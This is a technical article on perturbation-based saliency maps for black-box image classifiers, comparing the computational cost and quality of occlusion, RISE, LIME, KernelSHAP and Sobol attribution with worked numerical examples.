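# Perturbation-based saliency maps for black-box models: search methods, computational cost and speed-ups

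## What a perturbation-based saliency map is and what it costs

A saliency map shows how much each part of a model's input contributed to one output. For an image classifier, a model that gives an image a score for each possible category, the map is usually a heat map laid over the image. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, give the example of a model that labels a biopsy image malignant. A doctor would want to know whether the shape of the cells or a smudge on the slide produced the label.

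Perturbation-based methods build the map by hiding part of the image, running the model again and recording how far the score falls. The model under study is the base model, and one run of it on one input is a forward pass. Each altered image needs its own forward pass, and some methods use thousands of them for a single map, which is why so much of the research concerns the choice of what to hide.

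### An example with four regions

Take a photograph of a dog and cut it into four equal regions. The head fills the top left and the body the top right, with grass at the bottom left and a wall at the bottom right. Suppose that the base model gives the intact photograph a score of 0.90 for "dog". Now paint one region black at a time and read the new score. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

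| Hidden region | Score for "dog" | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| Head (top left) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Body (top right) | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Grass (bottom left) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Wall (bottom right) | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The score drop is the score on the intact image minus the score with the region hidden. Assigning each drop to its region gives the saliency map, which is bright on the head, dimmer on the body and almost dark below. The negative value means the score rose slightly when the wall was hidden, so the wall was weak evidence against "dog". The map required five forward passes, one for the intact photograph and four for the hidden versions.

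A mask records which pixels stay. It gives every pixel a value m, which is 1 for a pixel to keep and 0 for a pixel to hide, and many methods also allow values in between. Hidden pixels need something in their place, the fill. With x for the image, r for the fill and f for the model's score, the masked image and the score drop are:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · r

score drop = f(x) − f(x′)

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines the drop using the raw class score, before it is converted into a probability, while the example above uses the probability. The two versions can rank regions differently because a probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

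When a region is replaced, the drop in score reflects both the loss of the region and the effect of the fill. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, consider a constant colour, random noise and a blur, and warn that constant colours and noise create misleading artefacts more easily than blur because they introduce sharp contrasts. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may score highly as a balloon.

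In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods by three choices, which are how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to summarise the results as an influence for each feature. In the dog example, the choices are to paint a region black, watch the probability of "dog", and record how far it drops for each region on its own. The last choice largely determines how much computation is needed, because a summary over many combinations of regions needs far more than four versions of the image with parts hidden.

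### Black-box access and who needs it

Black-box access, in the strict sense, means that a user can only send inputs to the base model and read its output scores. The user cannot see the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) or the gradients (derivatives that measure how the score would respond to a small change in some other value). Petsiuk and colleagues use the term in this sense for RISE, their method based on random masks, and the dog example also needs only this access.

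Some users have no alternative to perturbation methods because they cannot compute the model's gradients. A company may sell online access to a model's scores but not its weights. An ensemble may combine a neural network with decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and a longer pipeline may contain a hard threshold or a table lookup that breaks the chain of derivatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that gradient methods assume a differentiable model, while perturbation methods require only black-box access. Cooper and colleagues give the example of hospital triage, where an ensemble takes in both clinical data and high-resolution scans.

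There is also a case for using perturbation when the model is fully open. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) argue in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the meaning of a perturbation-based map is clear from the outset, because the user changes the input and observes the effect. With most other methods, researchers produce a map first and then look for evidence that it means something.

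Those other methods use the network's internals and need much less computation. The best-known is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It takes the activations of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual feature. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, the reverse calculation that yields gradients. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG-16 network, but fast to compute. Cooper and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per map on photographs from the COCO dataset, against 53.4 seconds for the slowest perturbation method in their comparison.

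That slowest method is Extremal Perturbation, which Fong and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is not strictly black-box because it uses the model's gradients. It looks for the part of the image, of a fixed size, that keeps the score highest. The method starts with a mask that keeps everything. At each step, it blurs whatever the mask hides, computes the score and its gradient with respect to the mask, and shifts the mask a little in the direction that raises the score. If the user sets the size at 10% of the image, the method holds the mask to that size by sorting the mask's values and penalising their distance from a list that is 90% zeros and 10% ones. A smoothing step keeps the mask from breaking up into scattered pixels.

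In the published settings, this takes 1,600 steps for one size. The authors repeat it for six sizes between 5% and 80% of the image, for a total of 9,600 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the base model. They report the smallest size at which the kept part alone scores at least as high as the whole image.

Extremal Perturbation needs a backward pass through the model, so it cannot be used on a closed model. Yet Agarwal, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Explanation Learning*, list it among black-box techniques that study only inputs and outputs. Cooper and colleagues call it model-agnostic in the same passage that mentions its gradient descent, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) discusses it under a heading about black-box attribution.

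The confusion probably goes back to the method's forerunner. Fong and Vedaldi promise explanations for any black box, but their method extracts information from it "by computing its gradient". They seem to use "black box" for a model whose workings nobody understands, rather than in the strict sense of a model whose internals outsiders can't access. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore class the forerunner among the methods that need access to the model's internals.

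One could in principle estimate the gradient from scores alone by slightly changing each mask value in turn. The earlier method learns a 28 by 28 mask in 300 steps, so estimating the gradient this way would take 785 forward passes per step, or about 235,000 per map.

### How to count the cost

Hiding the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 forward passes, and Stefani and colleagues note that such a procedure can take several hours per image. Hiding patches of 10 by 10 pixels instead reduces this to roughly 500 passes but produces a coarser map.

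Testing regions one by one also misses combinations. If a photograph shows two dogs, either may be enough for a high score, so hiding one changes little and both receive a drop near zero. Only a mask that hides both reveals that they matter. Testing every combination is feasible only when there are few regions. Four regions give 2^4 = 16 masks, but a 7 by 7 grid, a common choice in this field, has 49 cells and therefore 2^49 masks, about 5.6 × 10^14. At a thousand forward passes per second, testing them all would take about 18,000 years, so any practical method tries only a tiny fraction of them.

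The running time also depends on how many passes can run in parallel. A graphics processor handles many images at once, so a batch of 64 takes far less than 64 times as long as one image. A method can batch its passes only if it can choose the masks without waiting for earlier results. A sequential round is a group of passes that must wait for the results of the previous group. The running time is roughly the sum, over all rounds, of the number of batches in the round multiplied by the time per batch.

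As a hypothetical example, three methods each use 64 forward passes on a processor that takes 10 milliseconds for a single image, 15 for a batch of 16 and 40 for a batch of 64.

| Schedule | Forward passes | Sequential rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All masks known in advance | 64 | 1 | 40 ms |
| Four groups of 16 | 64 | 4 | 60 ms |
| Each mask depends on the last result | 64 | 64 | 640 ms |

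The last method takes 16 times as long as the first for the same number of passes. The gap depends on how many images fit into memory at once. If the processor can hold only 16, the first method also needs four batches and 60 milliseconds, so it is no faster than the second.

The same effect appears among gradient methods. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at a series of images between a blank one and the real one. These images are all known beforehand, so they can share a batch. In a guided variant, each image depends on the previous result. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this variant as fundamentally slower on any hardware because its steps must run one after another.

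The clearest figures for black-box methods come from Agarwal and colleagues, whose method, RExL, trains an agent to choose regions one at a time. RExL takes 49 sequential steps on a 7 by 7 grid, while RISE at its published settings for ResNet50 uses 8,000 masks, all known in advance. RExL thus needs about 163 times fewer passes. But on ImageNet photographs it took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per map, depending on the version, and RISE took 8.9 seconds, so RExL was only five or six times faster. A RISE pass took about 1.1 milliseconds and a RExL step at least 30. Having to wait for the previous step explains only part of this difference, since each RExL step also runs the agent's own network.

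Optimisation researchers who study how to choose the best subset of a large collection call the total number of evaluations query complexity and the number of sequential rounds adaptive complexity (*Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity*, 2018). In *Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity*, Fahrbach, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2018) stress that using few rounds is not enough if the number of evaluations becomes prohibitive. Their guarantees hold for objectives with diminishing returns, where each added item contributes less as the set grows. A classifier's score need not have this property, so the guarantees do not carry over to saliency maps, although the terms do.

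Which count matters more depends on the user. If a service charges per query, the user pays for every pass, however the passes are grouped. Someone who needs maps for thousands of images can batch the same step across many images and so recover much of the speed that a sequential method loses, but a doctor waiting for a single map cannot. Published timings do not always separate these situations. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) times each perturbation method at the largest batch that the method's code and the memory allow, and states that the results are throughput, not the delay for a single image.

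### Three ways to score a map

A saliency map that takes less computation is useful only if it is still a good map. Most comparisons judge quality by one or more of three measures, none of which is sufficient on its own.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the first two, the deletion score and the insertion score. For the deletion score, an evaluator removes pixels from the image, most salient first, and runs the base model after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because the output drops sharply early on if the map ranks the important pixels first.

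In the dog example, the map ranks the regions in the order head, body, grass, wall. Suppose the output for "dog" starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.30, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.22. A bad map with the reverse order might produce 0.90, 0.92, 0.86, 0.56 and 0.02, with an area of 0.70.

For the insertion score, the evaluator instead starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels, again most salient first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the output for "dog" is 0.06, 0.60, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90 at successive steps, the insertion score is 0.72.

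Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for the two measures. For insertion, they use blur to avoid the sharp edges that appear when pieces of an image are added to a plain canvas. For deletion, they set the pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both measures need forward passes in addition to those used to make the map. Cooper and colleagues change 1% of the pixels at each step, which takes about 100 passes per curve.

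The pointing game compares the map with human annotation and needs no further passes. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the object that people have marked, and the result is the share of hits among all maps. In the example, the highest value, 0.60, lies on the dog's head, so it counts as a hit. Every pixel in that region has the same value, though, so the evaluator needs a rule for picking one. Fong and colleagues had this problem with Extremal Perturbation, whose masks are nearly all zeros and ones. They added up the masks for four sizes and blurred the sum, which left a single peak.

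## Sliding patches and random masks

### Occlusion

The simplest way to choose what to hide is to cover one square of the image at a time, as in the dog example. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used this test, called occlusion, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class.

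In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable label at each position, which changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but left the ball in view. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature inside the network responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

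If the image has side L and the patch has side w, and the patches do not overlap, the cost is one pass for the intact image and one for each patch:

forward passes = 1 + (L/w)²

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives:

| Patch side (pixels) | Size of the map | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 × 4 | 17 |
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 50 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 | 197 |
| 8 | 28 × 28 | 785 |

Halving the patch side roughly quadruples the number of model passes, and overlapping the patches raises it further. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, moving a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction and needs 442 passes, against 17 for squares of the same size laid side by side. The overlapping version gives a smoother map, but each drop in score still results from covering a whole 64-pixel square.

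### Why the patch size is a guess

Suppose the classifier recognises a dog by its face. A very small patch hides only one eye, so the rest of the face keeps the score high and the map stays almost dark. A very large patch hides the face and some of the lawn together, so the lawn lights up too. The best patch size depends on the size of the region the model relies on, which is part of what the user wants to find out.

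In practice, people try several patch sizes and look at the resulting maps. Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" with patches of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels, and judged 35 the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of face-recognition and other face models, used 15 pixels to balance resolution against computing time, and found that larger patches made the maps fuzzier but did not change the general pattern. A 35-pixel patch has more than five times the area of a 15-pixel one, so neither choice helps much in picking a size for a new model or a new kind of image.

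Anyone who picks the wrong patch size has to compute the whole map again, because the drops for one size do not determine the drops for another. As with the photograph of two dogs, the drops for small patches do not add up to the drop for a larger patch that covers them all. Only the pass on the intact image can be reused. On a 224-pixel image with non-overlapping patches, all six sizes that Selvaraju and colleagues tried would take 919 passes, compared with 50 for the 35-pixel size alone.

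### How RISE works

RISE hides many parts of the image at once, at random, and works out the importance of each part afterwards by averaging. Hidden cells that happen to be neighbours form larger patches, so a single run tests many shapes and sizes. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that this makes the method less sensitive to the size of the object than a fixed patch. At their settings, a 7 by 7 grid on a 224-pixel image, one map takes the following steps:

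1. Flip a fair coin for each of the 49 cells. Heads (1) keeps the cell and tails (0) hides it.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values so that the mask fades gradually between kept and hidden areas.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window, shifted by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
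4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the base model and read the score for the class.
5. Repeat with new masks, multiply each mask by its score, add up the results and divide by the expected number of masks in which a pixel is visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues started from a coarse grid for two reasons. Masks that switch single pixels on and off can act like an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to the input cause large changes in the score. There are also 2^50,176 such masks, far too many to sample well.

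With f and x as before, m₁ to m_N for the masks and p for the probability that a cell stays visible, the value of the map at pixel λ is:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / pN) · Σ f(x · mᵢ) · mᵢ(λ)

Multiplying by mᵢ(λ) removes the scores from masks that hide the pixel. The formula then sums the scores from masks that leave it visible and divides by pN, the expected number of such masks. The result estimates the mean score when the pixel is visible, which is how Covert and colleagues classify RISE. This interpretation is exact only if every mask value is zero or one, because with the blending in step 2, a mask that leaves the pixel half visible contributes half its score. LIME and KernelSHAP also start from random masks but fit an equation to the scores instead of averaging them.

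The four-region dog photograph from the previous section shows how the averaging behaves. Take four masks that each leave two regions visible, with these invented scores: head and body 0.86, head and grass 0.62, body and wall 0.25, grass and wall 0.08. Each region is visible twice, so its value is the mean of two scores. The table compares these values with the means over all 16 possible masks. (The further scores this needs, also invented, are 0.58 for head and wall, 0.28 for body and grass, 0.22 for the body alone and 0.05 for the grass alone. The rest appeared in the previous section.)

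| Region | Mean when visible, 4 masks | Mean when visible, 16 masks | Visible minus hidden, 16 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Wall | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

With four masks, the grass looks twice as important as the wall only because the grass appeared once alongside the head and the wall never did. Over all 16 masks, each region appears equally often with every other region, and the grass and wall look almost equally important.

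Even then, neither is near zero. The wall has a value of 0.46 because the average score over all masks is 0.45, and an irrelevant region gets a value close to that average. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) found RISE values between 0.016 and 0.023 on one image and between 0.375 and 0.550 on another in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, so no fixed threshold separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. From each pixel's value they subtract the mean score over the masks that hide it, as in the last column. This takes no extra passes and moves irrelevant pixels towards zero. When the means are taken over all masks, the subtraction never changes the order of the regions, so it makes the map easier to read but would not alter its deletion or insertion score.

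### Why it takes thousands of masks

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper classifier. They chose these numbers by experiment. Sampling theory gives an idea of what such numbers buy. If the scores of the masked images have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of the mean for one cell is:

standard error ≈ σ / √(pN)

If the standard deviation is 0.2 and half the cells are visible, then with 8,000 masks a cell is visible about 4,000 times, and the error is 0.2/√4,000, or about 0.003. With 80 masks, the error is 0.2/√40, or about 0.03. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many masks.

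On the second of Hatakeyama and colleagues' images, the map's values span 0.175, so an error of 0.003 hardly matters, but an error of 0.03 would obscure all but the strongest differences. On the first image, the values span only 0.007. The scores on that image probably varied much less than 0.2, but errors of a few thousandths would still make the map unreliable.

The RISE formula adds another error because it divides by the expected number of masks that leave a cell visible, not the actual number. With 8,000 masks, the actual number typically differs from the expected 4,000 by about 45, or 1.1%. If the mean score is 0.5, this shifts the cell's value by nearly 0.006, more than the sampling error above. Dividing by the actual number would remove the shift without any additional passes.

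*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a visible form of this problem. Random masks do not cover the image evenly, so the parts they leave visible most often can look salient by chance. The effect is worst when the object fills almost the entire photograph, because if the score barely changes from mask to mask, the weighted sum is little more than the average of the masks. RISE produced nearly the same map for every image of this kind.

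Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, measured how map quality grows with the number of masks. He used ResNet50 and 200 ImageNet photographs, and averaged over several grid sizes and two values of p. These are his results for RISE on the 142 photographs with a single object:

| Masks | Deletion score | Insertion score | Pointing game | Run-to-run deviation, pointing game |
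|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 76% | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.651 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.661 | 85% | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 0.091 | 0.670 | 87% | 0.04 |

The first 500 masks produce about two thirds of the total gain in insertion score. Later masks mainly make the result repeatable, which matters to someone who will see only one map of one image.

Repeatability remains a weakness even with far more masks. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 new masks per run. They counted a map as converged if no two of its runs differed by more than a set distance, and only 389 of the 1,000 passed. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since they took it from the peak of the observed distances and checked it by eye. The distance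 is also summed over all pixels, so it includes differences too small to change the order of the regions. By contrast, Petsiuk and colleagues report very small variation, a standard deviation of 0.0006 in the insertion score over three runs, but their figure is for the average over the whole ImageNet validation set, where the noise in individual maps largely cancels out.

The share of visible cells also affects convergence. One photograph of a goldfish failed the test at p = 0.5 and passed at p = 0.1, though only as the number of masks approached 32,768. On coarse grids, however, a low p wastes masks. With 16 cells and p = 0.1, about 19% of the masks hide the entire image and give no information about where the evidence lies. Sakowicz therefore changed the mask generator to rule out masks that hide or show everything.

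Using more masks does not reduce errors that come from the fill. Brunke and colleagues repeated the procedure with different fills, using only images whose maps had converged. For one photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another.

### Finer grids need more masks

A finer grid needs more masks, because smaller cells have smaller effects and the standard error for a cell depends on the number of masks, not the number of cells. Suppose each cell of the 7 by 7 grid is split into four, and the effects of the quarters add up to the effect of the whole. Each quarter then has a quarter of the effect on average, so the standard error must also fall to a quarter to stay in proportion. If the scores vary as much as before, this takes 16 times as many masks, or 128,000 instead of 8,000. The scores would probably vary less, because many small random holes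 even each other out. In a model that adds up the contributions of its regions, the standard deviation of the scores would halve, and four times as many masks would be enough.

Small cells also miss features that large ones detect because, as Sakowicz points out, a random pattern of small cells is less likely to hide or show a whole feature at once. In his experience, grids with fewer than 6 cells per side produce maps that settle quickly but are coarse, while grids with more than 12 produce noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeds 10,000.

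In his measurements at 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, going from a 4 by 4 grid to a 9 by 9 grid raised pointing-game accuracy from 71% to 86%, but almost doubled the run-to-run deviation of the insertion score, from 0.015 to 0.028. The 7 by 7 grid already reached 85% accuracy. In experiments by Brunke and colleagues, finer grids gave separate peaks for the individual animals in two photographs of dogs, but the differences between runs grew in one photograph and shrank in the other.

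Sakowicz also tried to get more detail from the same number of masks by replacing the square cells with irregular polygons. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 8,000 masks for ResNet50, this improved the deletion score by 7% and the insertion score by 1% but lowered pointing-game accuracy by 1.5%. Cell shape evidently matters less than cell size and the number of masks.

### One round, but many passes

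Neither occlusion nor RISE uses the score from one mask to choose the next, so all the passes can run in parallel on as many processors as the user has. The masks do not depend on the image either, so a user can generate one set of RISE masks and apply it to a whole collection of images. Because each pass outputs scores for every class, a user who has a map for "dog" only has to repeat the weighted sum to get one for "cat".

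The number of passes remains a problem. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that RISE is computationally heavy and suggest choosing fewer masks more intelligently. The computation grows with the size of the input. In digital pathology, a single scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) name the thousands of passes per slide as a main practical obstacle to RISE-style methods.

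Larger models need more computation for each pass. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports occlusion times for two current vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The test covered one cell of an 8 by 8 grid at a time in grey, which takes 65 queries by the formula above. It ran on one A100 graphics processor and used 20 samples, with images 512 pixels on the longer side and access only to the output scores.

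| Model | Time per occlusion map | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.80 s | 28 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 5.90 s | 91 ms |

The larger model has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion of them for each token, the unit in which it processes text and images. A model that used all 30 billion for each token would probably be slower. The test also uses the scores directly, so the model doesn't have to write out an answer.

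In a separate test on the smaller model, the occlusion maps did identify regions that affected its answers. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, greying out the eight highest-rated cells changed 49% of the answers the model had got right, compared with 8% for eight random cells.

Computing a 64-cell map takes a few seconds, which is practical for occasional use. At the same speed per query, the 8,000 masks of RISE would take almost 4 minutes on the smaller model and 12 minutes on the larger one, although larger batches might shorten this. *AnswerMap* introduces a method that needs fewer calls. It shows the model eight horizontal and eight vertical strips of the image, each on its own, and the paper applies it to the closed model GPT-6-sol with 16 calls. Occlusion on the same grid would need 65 calls, and RISE with its ResNet50 setting 8,000.

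## Statistical designs that need fewer masks

When RISE averages the scores for one region, the other regions visible in the masks add noise. Several methods extract more information from each score by fitting an equation to the scores, comparing masks that differ in one region, or measuring statistical dependence. They all fix their masks in advance, so they need only one round of model queries.

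### Fitting an equation to the scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them and records the scores. It then fits an equation with one weight per region:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here d is the number of regions, and zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weights φ₁ to φ_d form the saliency map. With f(z) for the base model's score under mask z, LIME looks for the weights that minimise the weighted squared error over all sampled masks:

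Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) sets how much each mask counts. In LIME it is exp(−D²/h²), where D is the distance between the masked and the intact image and h is a width the user chooses, so masks that hide little count most. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a few superpixels with Lasso, a regression that sets small weights to zero, and then fits the equation to only those.

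KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keeps the equation but changes the weighting. Its target is the Shapley value from game theory. For an image, this is the average change in score when a region appears, taken over all orders in which the regions could appear one after another. For a mask with s visible regions, the weighting is:

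π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

C(d, s) is the number of different masks with s visible regions. The weight is infinite for the masks that show nothing or everything, so the fitted equation has to match the model's scores for those two masks exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting to all 2^d masks with these weights gives the Shapley values, and that LIME's weighting does not.

The formula gives the most weight to masks that show very few cells or nearly all of them. If a user draws masks for a 7 by 7 grid in proportion to these weights, about 23% of them show only one cell or hide only one. RISE with p = 0.5, by contrast, almost always shows between 14 and 35 of the 49 cells.

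### A regression by hand

Take the dog photograph again and merge the grass and the wall into one background region. Three regions allow eight masks, and the scores for all of them have already appeared. With d = 3, the KernelSHAP formula gives 1/3 for every mask between the two extremes, so these masks all count equally. Start with five masks:

| Visible regions | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
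| Head and body | 0.86 |
| Head and background | 0.65 |
| Body and background | 0.30 |
| All | 0.90 |

1. The first and last rows fix φ₀ at 0.02 and the sum of the three weights at 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.
2. Each of the other rows hides one region and suggests a weight for it: 0.60 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0.04 for the background.
3. The suggestions add up to 0.89, which is 0.01 too much. The least-squares solution takes a third of the excess from each, leaving 0.597, 0.247 and 0.037.

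The other three masks show one region each, with scores of 0.56 for the head, 0.22 for the body and 0.08 for the background. Subtracting φ₀ gives a second set of estimates: 0.54, 0.20 and 0.06. The means of the two sets are 0.570, 0.225 and 0.050. Their sum, 0.845, is 0.035 too low, so each weight rises by a third of that difference. The results, 0.582, 0.237 and 0.062, are the exact Shapley values. The estimates from the first five masks were already within 0.025 of these values.

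### How many masks a fit needs

The equation has d + 1 unknowns, so it needs at least d + 1 masks, or 50 for a 7 by 7 grid. If the score really were a sum of separate contributions, 50 suitable masks would give exact weights. For real models, the number depends on how far the scores depart from such a sum. With half the cells visible and many more masks than cells, the typical error of a weight in an equally weighted fit is roughly:

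error ≈ 2τ / √N

N is the number of masks and τ is the standard deviation of the part of the scores that the equation doesn't explain. A plain comparison of means, visible minus hidden, has the same formula but with σ, the standard deviation of the scores, in place of τ. For the same error, the regression needs only a tenth as many masks if the equation explains 90% of the variance in the scores, and half as many if it explains half. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) likewise attributes the method's efficiency to using every score to estimate every weight.

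Published sample counts vary widely. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing example with random forests. Separately, they reported that explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took about 10 minutes. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) used 1,023 masks to fit weights for 256 patches, favouring solutions in which most weights are zero.

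Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP originally came without guidance on the number of masks. They estimate the variance of the weights during sampling, so a user can stop once it is small enough. They also recommend following each mask with its complement, which shows what the first one hid, so that every region is visible in exactly half the masks. With these pairs, the estimates converged faster in their experiments. One of their test cases was a prediction from census data, so the size of the gain may differ for images.

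### When regions interact

An additive equation cannot describe how one region's effect depends on another. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn. One model gives a score of 0.90 if at least one dog is visible, and another does so only if both are. Otherwise the score is 0. With all eight masks, KernelSHAP assigns 0.45 to each dog and 0 to the lawn for both models.

| Dogs visible | Score, one dog is enough | Score, both needed | Fitted equation |
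|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When one dog is visible, the equation is wrong by 0.45 for either model, and more masks cannot reduce this error because the fit already uses every possible mask. The map divides the credit fairly, but it does not show which of the two rules the model follows.

A small sample can give worse results. Suppose we apply the five masks from the regression above, which hide nothing, everything or one region, to the first model. Hiding any one region leaves the score at 0.90, which implies a weight of zero for all three regions. But the weights must add up to 0.90, so the least-squares solution gives 0.30 to each region, including the lawn.

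LIME's weighting leads to different maps. If its width is so narrow that only masks with at most one hidden region count, each dog gets 0 from the first model and 0.90 from the second. These scores distinguish the two rules, but the zeros repeat occlusion's failure to find either dog important in the first model. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that the two weightings distribute non-linear effects differently among the features.

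Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear equation fits the sampled scores and showing the user the result. This requires no extra passes through the model.

### Sobol attribution

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrow a measure that engineers and physicists use to find the most influential inputs of a simulation. The total-order Sobol index of a cell is the share of the variance in the score that involves that cell, alone or together with others:

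total-order index of cell i = E[Var(f | all other cells)] / Var(f)

The numerator is the variance of the score when only cell i varies and the other cells are fixed, averaged over all settings of those other cells. The denominator is the variance of the score when all cells vary.

If the masks show each dog half the time, the index is 2/3 for each dog and 0 for the lawn under either rule. A first-order index, which leaves out interactions, would be 1/3 for each dog. The difference between the two indices shows that the dogs interact, but again not which rule applies.

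The method estimates the index as follows:

1. Draw two sets of N masks, A and B. The cells take values between 0 and 1, so a cell can also be partly darkened.
2. For each cell i, make another set Cᵢ by copying A and replacing only the values of cell i with those from B.
3. Run the base model on all the masks.
4. For each cell, square the differences between the scores of A and Cᵢ, add them up, and divide by 2N and by the variance of the scores in A.

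Each mask in A differs from its partner in Cᵢ only in cell i, so any difference in the model's output is due to that cell. The lawn therefore gets exactly zero, however small N is. The mask values come from a quasi-random sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the range more evenly than random draws. In a standard Sobol sequence, the first 32 values for a cell include one in each of 32 equal intervals, whereas random draws would leave some intervals empty and put several values in others.

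The price is a separate set of masks for every cell:

forward passes = N · (d + 2)

| Grid | Cells | Passes with N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 1,632 |
| 11 × 11 | 121 | 3,936 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 6,336 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 25,152 |

Fel and colleagues used the 11 by 11 grid and compared it with RISE at 8,000 passes on 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Model | Deletion, Sobol | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, Sobol | Insertion, RISE |
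|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.370 | 0.546 |
| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.313 | 0.484 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.309 | 0.439 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.331 | 0.443 |

Sobol attribution used half as many passes as RISE and did slightly better on deletion but much worse on insertion. Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it tests the model on images far from the original. In the pointing game with ResNet50, Sobol attribution scored 89.6% on the VOC dataset and 57.3% on COCO, compared with 86.4% and 54.7% for RISE. It took 6.4 seconds per map, while RISE took 13.2.

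They also reduced the number of passes. On ResNet50V2 the deletion score was 0.151 with 492 passes, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with 2,460, and it barely changed with more. A quarter of RISE's passes was enough to match RISE's deletion score. Using first-order indices instead worsened the score from 0.121 to 0.170, which Fel and colleagues take as evidence that interactions matter. Some of that gap may be noise, since the first-order estimate compares masks that have only one cell in common.

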